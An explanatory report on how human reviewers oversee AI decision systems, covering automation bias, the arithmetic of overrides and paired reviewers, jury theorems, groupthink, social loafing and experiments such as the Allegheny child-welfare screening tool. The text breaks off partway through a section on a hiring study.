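# Team Composition and Challenge Behaviour in Human Oversight of AI Systems

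## What human reviewers of AI output do and how their work is judged

Human oversight of AI means appointing people to check what an AI system recommends or does, and to step in when it goes wrong. These people, called reviewers, may check an output before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices rely on human oversight, and EU law requires it for AI systems in high-risk uses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the reviewer's job into monitoring (watching the system for signs of trouble) and intervening (correcting an output, halting the process or escalating a case). They consider oversight effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

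The presence of a human reviewer is little evidence that oversight works. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some decision-makers accept the system's suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle. The quality of oversight therefore depends a good deal on who the reviewers are, whether they work alone or together, and whether they object when something looks wrong.

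### A caseworker and a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at the child-welfare office take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. A report is "screened in" if the county sends an investigator to the family and "screened out" if it does not. State law requires an investigation for some allegations of abuse. County staff decide the rest, which mostly concern neglect, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) puts their load at more than 80 decisions a day. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years.

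Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how screeners use a risk-scoring tool. The screener reviews the allegations and the family's history, then runs the tool. Usually it shows a score, and the screener decides what to do with the report. If the score is above 17 and the report involves a child of 16 or under, the tool shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score. Investigation then becomes the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to screen the report out. A low-risk notice recommends screening the report out, but the screener can override it without approval.

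Having a person screen calls is useful partly because the screener knows things the model does not. The model works from administrative records, while the screener also has the caller's account of what is happening now. During the tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores better than the faulty ones they were shown. But screeners have little chance to learn on the job. Investigators work in separate offices and never see the score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had referred or turned away.

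### Before, during and after

The Allegheny screener approves decisions one at a time, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". Other reviewers are "on the loop", meaning they watch the system act by itself and can stop it. Auditors review a sample of decisions that have already taken effect.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that checking in real time can matter most because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. But a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report sees only one patient, and a slow decline in the system's accuracy, or a tendency to treat one group worse than another, may show up only across hundreds of cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore want further layers of oversight above the radiologist: developers who track performance over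 time and can retrain the system, and compliance officers who can make them do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a mix that depends on the stakes, with people monitoring the system in general and a person in the loop for cases above a set value or involving vulnerable people.

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically choose reviewers who are either subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or specialists trained in how AI systems fail.

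### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the screener sees a low-risk notice and closes the report, although the caller has described a small child left alone for days. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the screener never opens the record of an earlier removal because no notice appeared.

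Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known error rate warrants. A missed error does not prove complacency, because someone who spot-checks one output in a hundred from a system that almost never fails may be acting sensibly and will still miss the occasional failure.

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), drawing on experiments that mostly predate modern AI. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and practice alone does not prevent it. Automation bias leads people to make omission and commission errors when they use an imperfect aid to make decisions. Both problems involve attention, because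 people often fail to take in the information that would have revealed the machine's mistake.

Checking and weighing can still fail separately. A screener who has three calls waiting and never opens the file has checked too little, whatever they decide. Another who reads the whole file, finds an entry that contradicts the score, and sides with the score anyway has checked enough but weighed the evidence badly. A lighter workload should help the first screener but may not help the second. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in teams, so adding a colleague would not obviously prevent it.

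Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes, regardless of the reviewer's state of mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Their review also found little evidence on working professionals. Of the 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 tested novices.

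### Willingness and skill

A challenge is any act that disputes the machine's recommendation, whether by asking for evidence, escalating, refusing approval or overriding. An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. For example, an Allegheny screener who asks to screen out a high-risk report is making a challenge. It becomes an override only if the supervisor agrees, so a count of overrides leaves out the challenges that supervisors refuse.

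Reviewers need to be willing to challenge AI output and, separately, able to pick the right cases to challenge. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, authority and expertise among the things a reviewer must have in order to act, and EDPS points out that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the machine proves right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the distinction using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer objects.

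Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A overrides 30 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the right ones. Reviewer B overrides 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always introduces an error. The table also includes a reviewer who never overrides and one who overrides 50 cases at random.

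| Reviewer | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| A | 30 | 20 | 5% | 40 |
| B | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 105 |
| Random (on average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% | 95 |

B catches more of the machine's mistakes than A does but still leaves more than twice as many errors as the machine would have made alone, so more challenge has made the decisions worse. The override rate doesn't show who is doing well, since A and the random reviewer have the same one. With yes/no decisions, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong. That share is 60% for A and about 30% for B.

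B is only slightly less skilled than A at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The usual measure of this skill, called sensitivity or d′, takes the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides and the share of right outputs that they override, converts each into standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A scores about 2.3 and B about 2.1. The larger difference is that B objects more readily, so B might do nearly as well as A by demanding stronger grounds before overriding.

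This comparison of A and B assumes that all errors do equal harm and that the machine has a particular error rate. A lets 20 wrong outputs through and B only 10, so B is the better reviewer if accepting a wrong output does more than 7.5 times as much damage as making a right one wrong. In child protection, some people would accept that ratio. The machine's error rate matters because B fixes 80% of wrong outputs but spoils 10% of right ones, and so reduces the total number of errors only if the machine is wrong in more than one case in nine. A reviewer who was useful with a poor system can therefore become harmful when a better one replaces it, even if their behaviour stays the same.

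### Judging the work without an answer key

Workplaces seldom have an answer key like the one in the example. In an early study that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the screen-ins that the tool had made mandatory. That figure alone does not show whether the supervisors used sound judgement or left many children at risk.

Rittenhouse and colleagues use later removals from home to measure errors. By that measure, both needless investigations and missed cases fell after the tool was introduced, for Black and White children alike. This is decent evidence about the staff and the tool together, but it does not show whether any particular override was correct. Removal is also an official decision, so harm that officials never discover is not counted.

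Experts would sometimes disagree about what a reviewer should have decided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as a sign of unfairness under the example's numerical test. With ten candidates of each sex, however, the gap is one person, so whether a reviewer who lets it pass has made an error is partly a matter of judgement.

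Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers. Many then measure how far people follow the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one such measure, the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer. Another, used for numerical estimates, is how far people move towards that answer. For example, someone who goes from 100 to 130 after the AI suggests 160 has moved halfway. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

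A better method has participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two ratios based on this method. The first is how often people switched when their initial answer was wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. An ideal reviewer scores 100% on both, while one who always accepts or always rejects the advice scores 100% on one and zero on the other. The method requires a record of the reviewer's first answer, which few workplaces keep.

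Organisations can do better than counting overrides. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) pairs override frequency with the error detection rate, and suggests auditing a fixed sample of decisions, for instance 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome. It also recommends planting artificial faults where they can't harm anyone. Organisers know where these faults are, so they can check whether reviewers catch them, but only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant. The checklist treats a frequent need for correction as a defect in the system, which should stay out of use until it is fixed. All of these measures cost money. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

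### Different people, different judgements

Reviewers also differ in ways other than skill and readiness to object, the only differences considered so far. Background diversity means differences in demographic traits, profession, training or life experience, while cognitive diversity means differences in how people weigh evidence and reach a judgement. An employer can find background differences in a personnel file, but has to infer cognitive differences from how people decide the same or similar cases.

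Reviewers with different levels of experience sometimes judge the same cases differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared Allegheny screeners who faced reports with the same characteristics and the same displayed scores, and found that senior staff consistently screened in more of them than junior and temporary staff did. This does not establish that the senior staff's lower threshold for action was better or worse, or that the groups noticed different things. Two reviewers from very different backgrounds may also have had the same training and miss the same cases.

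A tool can also narrow such differences. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that screeners varied less in their treatment of Black and White families after the tool was introduced. This is welcome if the earlier variation was arbitrary, but not if some screeners had been catching what others missed.

This leaves three empirical questions. Does a second reviewer help, given that people may work less hard when they share responsibility (social loafing) or keep quiet for the sake of agreement (groupthink)? Does it help more if the second reviewer differs from the first, so that the two are less likely to err on the same cases? What leads reviewers to object when they should, without objecting to everything else?

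## Theory: when a second or different reviewer should catch more errors

Suppose two reviewers separately check an AI system's output, and the organisation fixes an error if either of them objects. An error then survives only if both miss it. Let p be each reviewer's miss rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer lets through. If the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of the other's, the chance that both miss an error is p × p. If each reviewer misses half of the errors, 25% survive, which is half as many as with one reviewer.

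Two people with the same training who read the same file will probably not be independent. They will tend to miss the same errors, and the correlation r measures how strongly: it is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same ones. To bring r into the calculation, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus p². Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and r is the covariance divided by that variance. Rearranging gives:

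P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, this is 0.25 + 0.15, or 40%, so the second reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors the first missed.

Sharing the work may also change p. If each reviewer relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and their individual miss rate rises from 50% to 70%, the pair misses 49% of errors even if their misses are fully independent. The organisation is then paying two people for almost the same result as one careful reviewer, who would miss 50%.

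| Each reviewer's miss rate | Correlation r | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 62% |

With both problems at once, as in the bottom row, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer alone.

A weaker reviewer can sometimes be the better addition. When the two reviewers' miss rates differ, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For example, a manager whose existing reviewer misses 50% of errors might choose between a stronger colleague with similar habits (who misses 40%, with r = 0.6) and a weaker one who errs independently (who misses 60%, with r = 0). The pair would miss about 35% of errors with the stronger colleague and 30% with the weaker one, but few managers know r, which they would need to make this comparison.

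All of this assumes that one objection is enough to stop an output. Under that rule, adding a reviewer also stops more correct outputs. If each reviewer objects to 10% of the correct outputs, at least one of two independent reviewers will object to 19%. Some workplaces instead require two people to agree before overriding an output. The Allegheny screener who wants to screen out a high-risk report needs a supervisor's approval, so the county overturns a mistaken notice only if both people see the mistake. With p = 0.5, they both see it 25% of the time if they are independent and 40% of the time if r = 0.6. When an override takes two votes, reviewers whose judgements are less correlated will correct fewer of the machine's errors but also make fewer mistaken overrides.

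### Why a shared AI answer raises the correlation

Reviewers who work separately can still make correlated errors because they respond to common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy room as examples. If one reviewer gets the answer right, the shared evidence was probably not misleading, so the others are more likely to be right too.

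An AI answer that all reviewers see before deciding is also a shared cause of their errors. Suppose that without it, every error is equally hard to spot and each reviewer independently misses half of them. Now suppose the reviewers see the AI's answer first. Half of the wrong answers are plausible and come with a fluent explanation, and each reviewer misses 89% of those. The other half are absurd enough to make reviewers suspicious, and each reviewer misses only 11% of them. The average miss rate is still 50%, but two reviewers who never confer will both miss 79% of the plausible errors and 1% of the absurd ones. That averages out at 40%, the same as the formula gives for r = 0.6.

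More generally, if two reviewers decide separately and find the same errors hard, r is the variance of the miss rate across errors, divided by p(1 − p). Showing both reviewers the AI's answer raises r to the extent that it makes some errors much easier to miss than others. An answer that was equally persuasive every time would raise p and leave r unchanged. In either case, more errors get past both reviewers.

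Adding reviewers does not correct for misleading evidence if they all rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, considered jurors who differ only in how they interpret their shared evidence. As the jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the one that an ideal interpreter of the evidence would give. But if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, even the ideal interpreter may convict, and so may a jury of thousands. The jury's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

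Dietrich and List's model fits a panel that sees only an AI-written summary of each case, although they were not writing about AI. If the summary points to the wrong conclusion in 10% of cases, the accuracy of a majority vote levels off at 90% as the panel grows. Giving reviewers the original file could raise that limit.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for consulting more people is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of people vote on a yes/no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101.

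The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single member when each member is right less than half the time. This can happen in oversight, because reviewers who judge most outputs correctly may still miss most of the AI's errors. If three independent reviewers each miss 70% of AI errors, a majority vote misses 78% of them. A rule that lets any one of the three stop the output misses 34%, but it also produces more false alarms.

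According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. People's judgments are plausibly independent only among cases with the same common causes, such as the same misleading witness, and in those cases people are often wrong more than half the time. A later version of the theorem requires only that people be competent more often than not. Under that version, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

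In the theorem, diversity means that reviewers' errors are independent. Two reviewers may be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different cases, for example because one knows the regulations and the other knows the neighbourhood. Discussion before the vote gives each reviewer more information, but it also makes their votes more alike.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make the bolder claim that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals. Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which problem solvers, or agents, search for high values among 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moves forward by one of those steps whenever that leads to a higher value,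 and stops when none of them does. In a team, each agent starts where the previous one got stuck, and the team stops when no member can improve on the result.

With steps of up to 12 points there are 1,320 possible agents. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.6 and teams of ten random agents averaged 94.5. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random teams were more varied, and their members were only slightly less able. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. The gap in ability between a hospital's best radiologists and randomly chosen staff would be far bigger.

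Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. The theorem assumes that agents never make a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that some other agent can make progress wherever one gets stuck, and that there is a single best agent. Under these assumptions, a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the best individuals for some group sizes.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem has almost no content, because the random draw can pick the same agent any number of times. If there are six agents, a team picked by fifty rolls of a die will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the best fifty picks are kept, the team will be fifty copies of the single best agent, who sometimes fails. The theorem therefore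 compares the whole pool with one of its members, and no employer has to choose between those two.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the typical random team, and Thompson concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the original result. But the measure is crude, because it treats an agent with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6. One reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the cause and calls for measuring it more carefully. Another, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but grants that the point about randomisation is valuable.

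The simulation has held up better than the theorem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation and found that random teams won on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes. They also report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson. But in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) agrees with Thompson about the theorem and offers a rival theorem without the copies, in which ability beats diversity.

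Grim and colleagues raise another objection, which matters more for reviewers. On a purely random landscape, the agents that score best are lucky, and their success does not carry over to the next landscape. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in value, skill did carry over, and teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams. Reviewing AI output is presumably more like the second kind of landscape, since someone who reads scans well this month will probably read them well next month.

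There is little evidence from people to compare with the simulations. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that Krause and colleagues found the predicted advantage for diversity when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on a statistical problem.

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that Hong and Page's theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, such as accepting or rejecting an output. An agent who can improve on the worse of two options will always find the best answer, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The theorem is more relevant to open-ended work, such as improving an AI-written treatment plan. However, Hong and Page's agents all recognise an improvement as soon as one of them finds it, whereas a reviewer who finds a flaw may have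 to persuade colleagues that it is one.

### Whether demographic differences help

Condorcet's argument requires reviewers who make mistakes on different cases. Hong and Page's argument requires people who search for answers in different ways but agree on which answers are better. Neither requires reviewers to differ in age, sex or ethnicity. Hong and Page distinguish "identity diversity", which includes differences in training as well as demographic traits, from the "functional diversity" in their model. They think it plausible that identity diversity often leads to functional diversity, but warn that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust.

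There is some reason to expect reviewers from different backgrounds to catch different errors. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) draws on work in the philosophy of science which holds that people's social position affects what they know and which explanations occur to them. A reviewer from a family that lived on seasonal wages, for example, might see at once why a fraud-detection system has flagged an honest benefit claim. But if that reviewer and a colleague from a different background learned the job from the same manual, they may make the same mistakes on most other cases.

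Organisations also mean different things by a "diverse" panel. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish equal shares for every group, shares that match a reference population, and a deliberate shift away from whichever group has been dominant. If one ethnic group makes up 40% of the population and three others 20% each, a panel with a quarter from each group meets the first definition but not the second. All three matter for fairness, but an organisation can't work out r from any of them. To estimate r, it would have to give its reviewers the same cases with known errors and count how often they miss the same errors.

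### Groupthink

A reviewer who notices something the others missed still has to mention it. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in 1972, after comparing policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion with successes such as the Marshall Plan. *Group deliberation* (jasoncollins.blog) reproduces Newell and colleagues' summary of Janis's model, which lists five causes: a close-knit group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, no set procedure for finding and weighing information, and little hope of finding a better option than the leader's.

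The symptoms of groupthink include a sense of invulnerability, explaining away warnings, pressure on dissenters and self-censorship. Some members become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest. Janis predicted that such groups would make poor decisions because they don't question weak arguments or stop bad plans. His theory implies that a review panel is most at risk when it is friendly and isolated and its manager has championed the AI system.

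Some of the groupthink model has experimental support. Newell and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, which found that groups preferred information supporting their choice, and that this preference was stronger when more members had made that choice before the discussion. The result fits the model, but it tests only one part of it and could have other explanations. Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that there was almost no direct evidence for the model as a whole, and later that the groupthink label had held back research by lumping separate problems together.

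Janis's cases cannot fill the gap, because anyone who already knows that a decision ended badly can easily spot symptoms of groupthink. The model is also very easy to apply. Two people who co-wrote the summary wrote to a magazine in March 2003 diagnosing groupthink in the governments preparing to invade Iraq. They now think the concept is useful for drawing attention to how groups go wrong, but want researchers to move on to other models.

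Objections can go unraised in a group even when none of Janis's causes is present. A member may reasonably defer to a colleague with a good record, or may keep quiet to protect their own reputation. Groups also tend to overlook information that only one member holds. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus, summarised by jasoncollins.blog, groups chose the best candidate for student president 83% of the time when every member had all the information. When the researchers split the information so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, the groups rarely chose the best one, although together they still had all the information. Reviewers who each hold one piece of evidence against an AI output could fail in the same way.

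### Social loafing and redundancy

Social loafing takes effect earlier, because a reviewer who looks less hard may never find the error. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a related problem, free-riding, in a team whose members each choose how carefully to watch for errors. Care takes effort, and everyone suffers the same penalty if an error gets past the whole team. With more colleagues, each person's care is less likely to determine whether an error is caught, so everyone takes less care.

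The larger team catches more errors only if its members don't slacken too much. If each further bit of slackening saves them much less effort than the last, they slacken only a little and the team improves. If the savings shrink slowly, they slacken a lot and the team gets worse. On the border between these cases, adding people doesn't change the share of errors the team misses. For example, someone who would miss 50% of errors alone misses 71% as one of two reviewers and 79% as one of three, and the team still misses 50%.

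The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, sets out the three mechanisms:

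- **Common-mode failure:** one cause defeats all the safeguards together, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 aircraft cut all three of its hydraulic lines. For reviewers, this is a high r.
- **Shirking:** each person does less because others are also checking, which raises p.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they feel protected. A company might release an AI system with less testing because human reviewers will check its output.

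Norman adds the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them, but one crash cannot show that fewer reviewers would have caught it.

How much redundancy helps depends on how effective each guard is and how much that effectiveness falls as guards are added, and nobody had figures for either. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, started with Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then tried smaller reductions, multiplying every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard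 succeeds, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions, but they differ on the effect of a third and any after that. Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible, since many real sites employ large guard forces that do not appear to be useless. Bunn adds that a larger force has options a smaller one lacks, such as working in pairs so that a single traitor cannot act alone. Mock attacks could supply the missing data. The equivalent for AI reviewers is to plant known errors and compare how many get past teams of different sizes.

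The table leaves out common-mode failure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force with all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two of them. Common-mode failure made extra guards counterproductive, while shirking mainly wasted them and worsened the common-mode problem.

### When it pays to object

A reviewer who suspects an error still has to decide whether to object, and the personal consequences may matter. A simple model illustrates how. Let q be the reviewer's probability that the AI is wrong. A correct challenge brings the reviewer a personal gain of B, a mistaken one costs them C, and any challenge takes effort k. Staying silent brings nothing. The expected gain from objecting is qB − (1 − q)C − k, so a self-interested reviewer objects when:

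q > (C + k)/(B + C)

Suppose a correct challenge earns a brief thank-you (B = 1), a mistaken one brings a reprimand (C = 4), and the paperwork is moderate (k = 0.5). The reviewer will then object only when more than 90% sure the AI is wrong. If the organisation instead rewards good catches and forgives mistakes (B = 4, C = 1), the threshold falls to 30%. If the effort (k) exceeds the gain from being right (B), the reviewer never objects, even when certain.

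A 90% threshold is especially hard to meet when the AI is usually right. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the reviewer needs evidence 171 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With a 30% threshold, the evidence only needs to be about eight times as likely. So as a system improves, reviewers with the same incentives will speak up less often, and sometimes they will be justified in staying silent.

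The lower threshold is not always better. A threshold of 30% is too low for overriding a yes/no output if all errors do equal harm, because some of the reviewer's objections will be more likely wrong than right. It may be sensible for asking to see the evidence, which does little harm if the AI turns out to be right. Incentives of this kind affect how readily people object, not how well they tell good outputs from bad ones.

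The model also omits any penalty for silence. If a reviewer incurs a penalty S for staying quiet about a real error, the threshold becomes (C + k)/(B + C + S). With the same values for the thank-you and the reprimand as before, a penalty of 4 lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. A sense of duty would also lower it, and for some reviewers may outweigh all the other terms in the formula.

A colleague can push the threshold back up. If two reviewers share the credit for a catch, so that B falls from 4 to 2 while C stays at 1, each now needs to be 50% sure instead of 30%. A colleague's silence is also evidence that the AI is right. Suppose a reviewer facing the 90% threshold is 92% sure that the AI is wrong, but a colleague who objects to half of all wrong outputs and a tenth of right ones has said nothing. If the two judge independently, the reviewer should now be only 86% sure and will keep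 quiet, and the colleague may be keeping quiet for the same reason.

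## Experiments on people who review alone

The formulas for pairs of reviewers start from p, the share of errors that one person misses. Laboratory experiments can measure p because the researchers plant the errors. The researchers can also choose at random who gets the machine's help, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the machine with some confidence.

### A flight simulation

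One such experiment came out of a NASA-funded project on cockpit automation, long before modern AI. In *Automation*, Skitka describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

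The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so anyone in doubt only had to look at another part of the screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

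Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The middle row of this table is the difference between the other two.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| The 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| The 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |

The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six, so it was worth having unless the errors it caused were on average more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. If the students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on roughly one event in five.

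The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they deferred to it. Those who said it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that they had stopped looking. But Skitka asked about this afterwards, and students who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they remembered doing.

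### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Skitka compared students who had help from a machine with students who had no help. A human assistant who made the same mistakes might have misled the first group just as much. To test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers can show everyone the same wrong advice and change only its stated source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grader had. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The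 teachers then gave their own mark.

The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0. In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.38 when the mark was attributed to a "colleague" and 1.58 when it was attributed to an "AI", an unadjusted difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of 1.38.

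In the lenient version, the gap was 1.93 with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.63 to 0.41) and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a model combining both versions, though, the label did matter more when the mark was harsh.

The label made less difference than the mark itself. Under every label, the average gap was about half of the original three-point error or more, even though the teachers could count the correct answers. Careless reviewing may not explain the whole gap. Several teachers commented that marks should allow for illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home, and a teacher with that view may not accept 2 as the fair mark for a struggling student.

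To find out why the AI label mattered, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. They then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating explained. For harsh marks, perceived ability explained about 73% and perceived responsibility about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. On this account, teachers let a harsh mark stand when they believed the grader was competent and accountable. For lenient marks, teachers rated the AI poorly on all five qualities, and poorer ratings were associated with fuller corrections.

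This explanation is less certain than the main result. The teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit that choice. The paper also states that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more competent.

The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups could be due to chance. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work.

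### Biased recommendations about job applicants

Bias in a hiring system is harder to catch than a wrong mark, which a teacher can spot by counting. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups.

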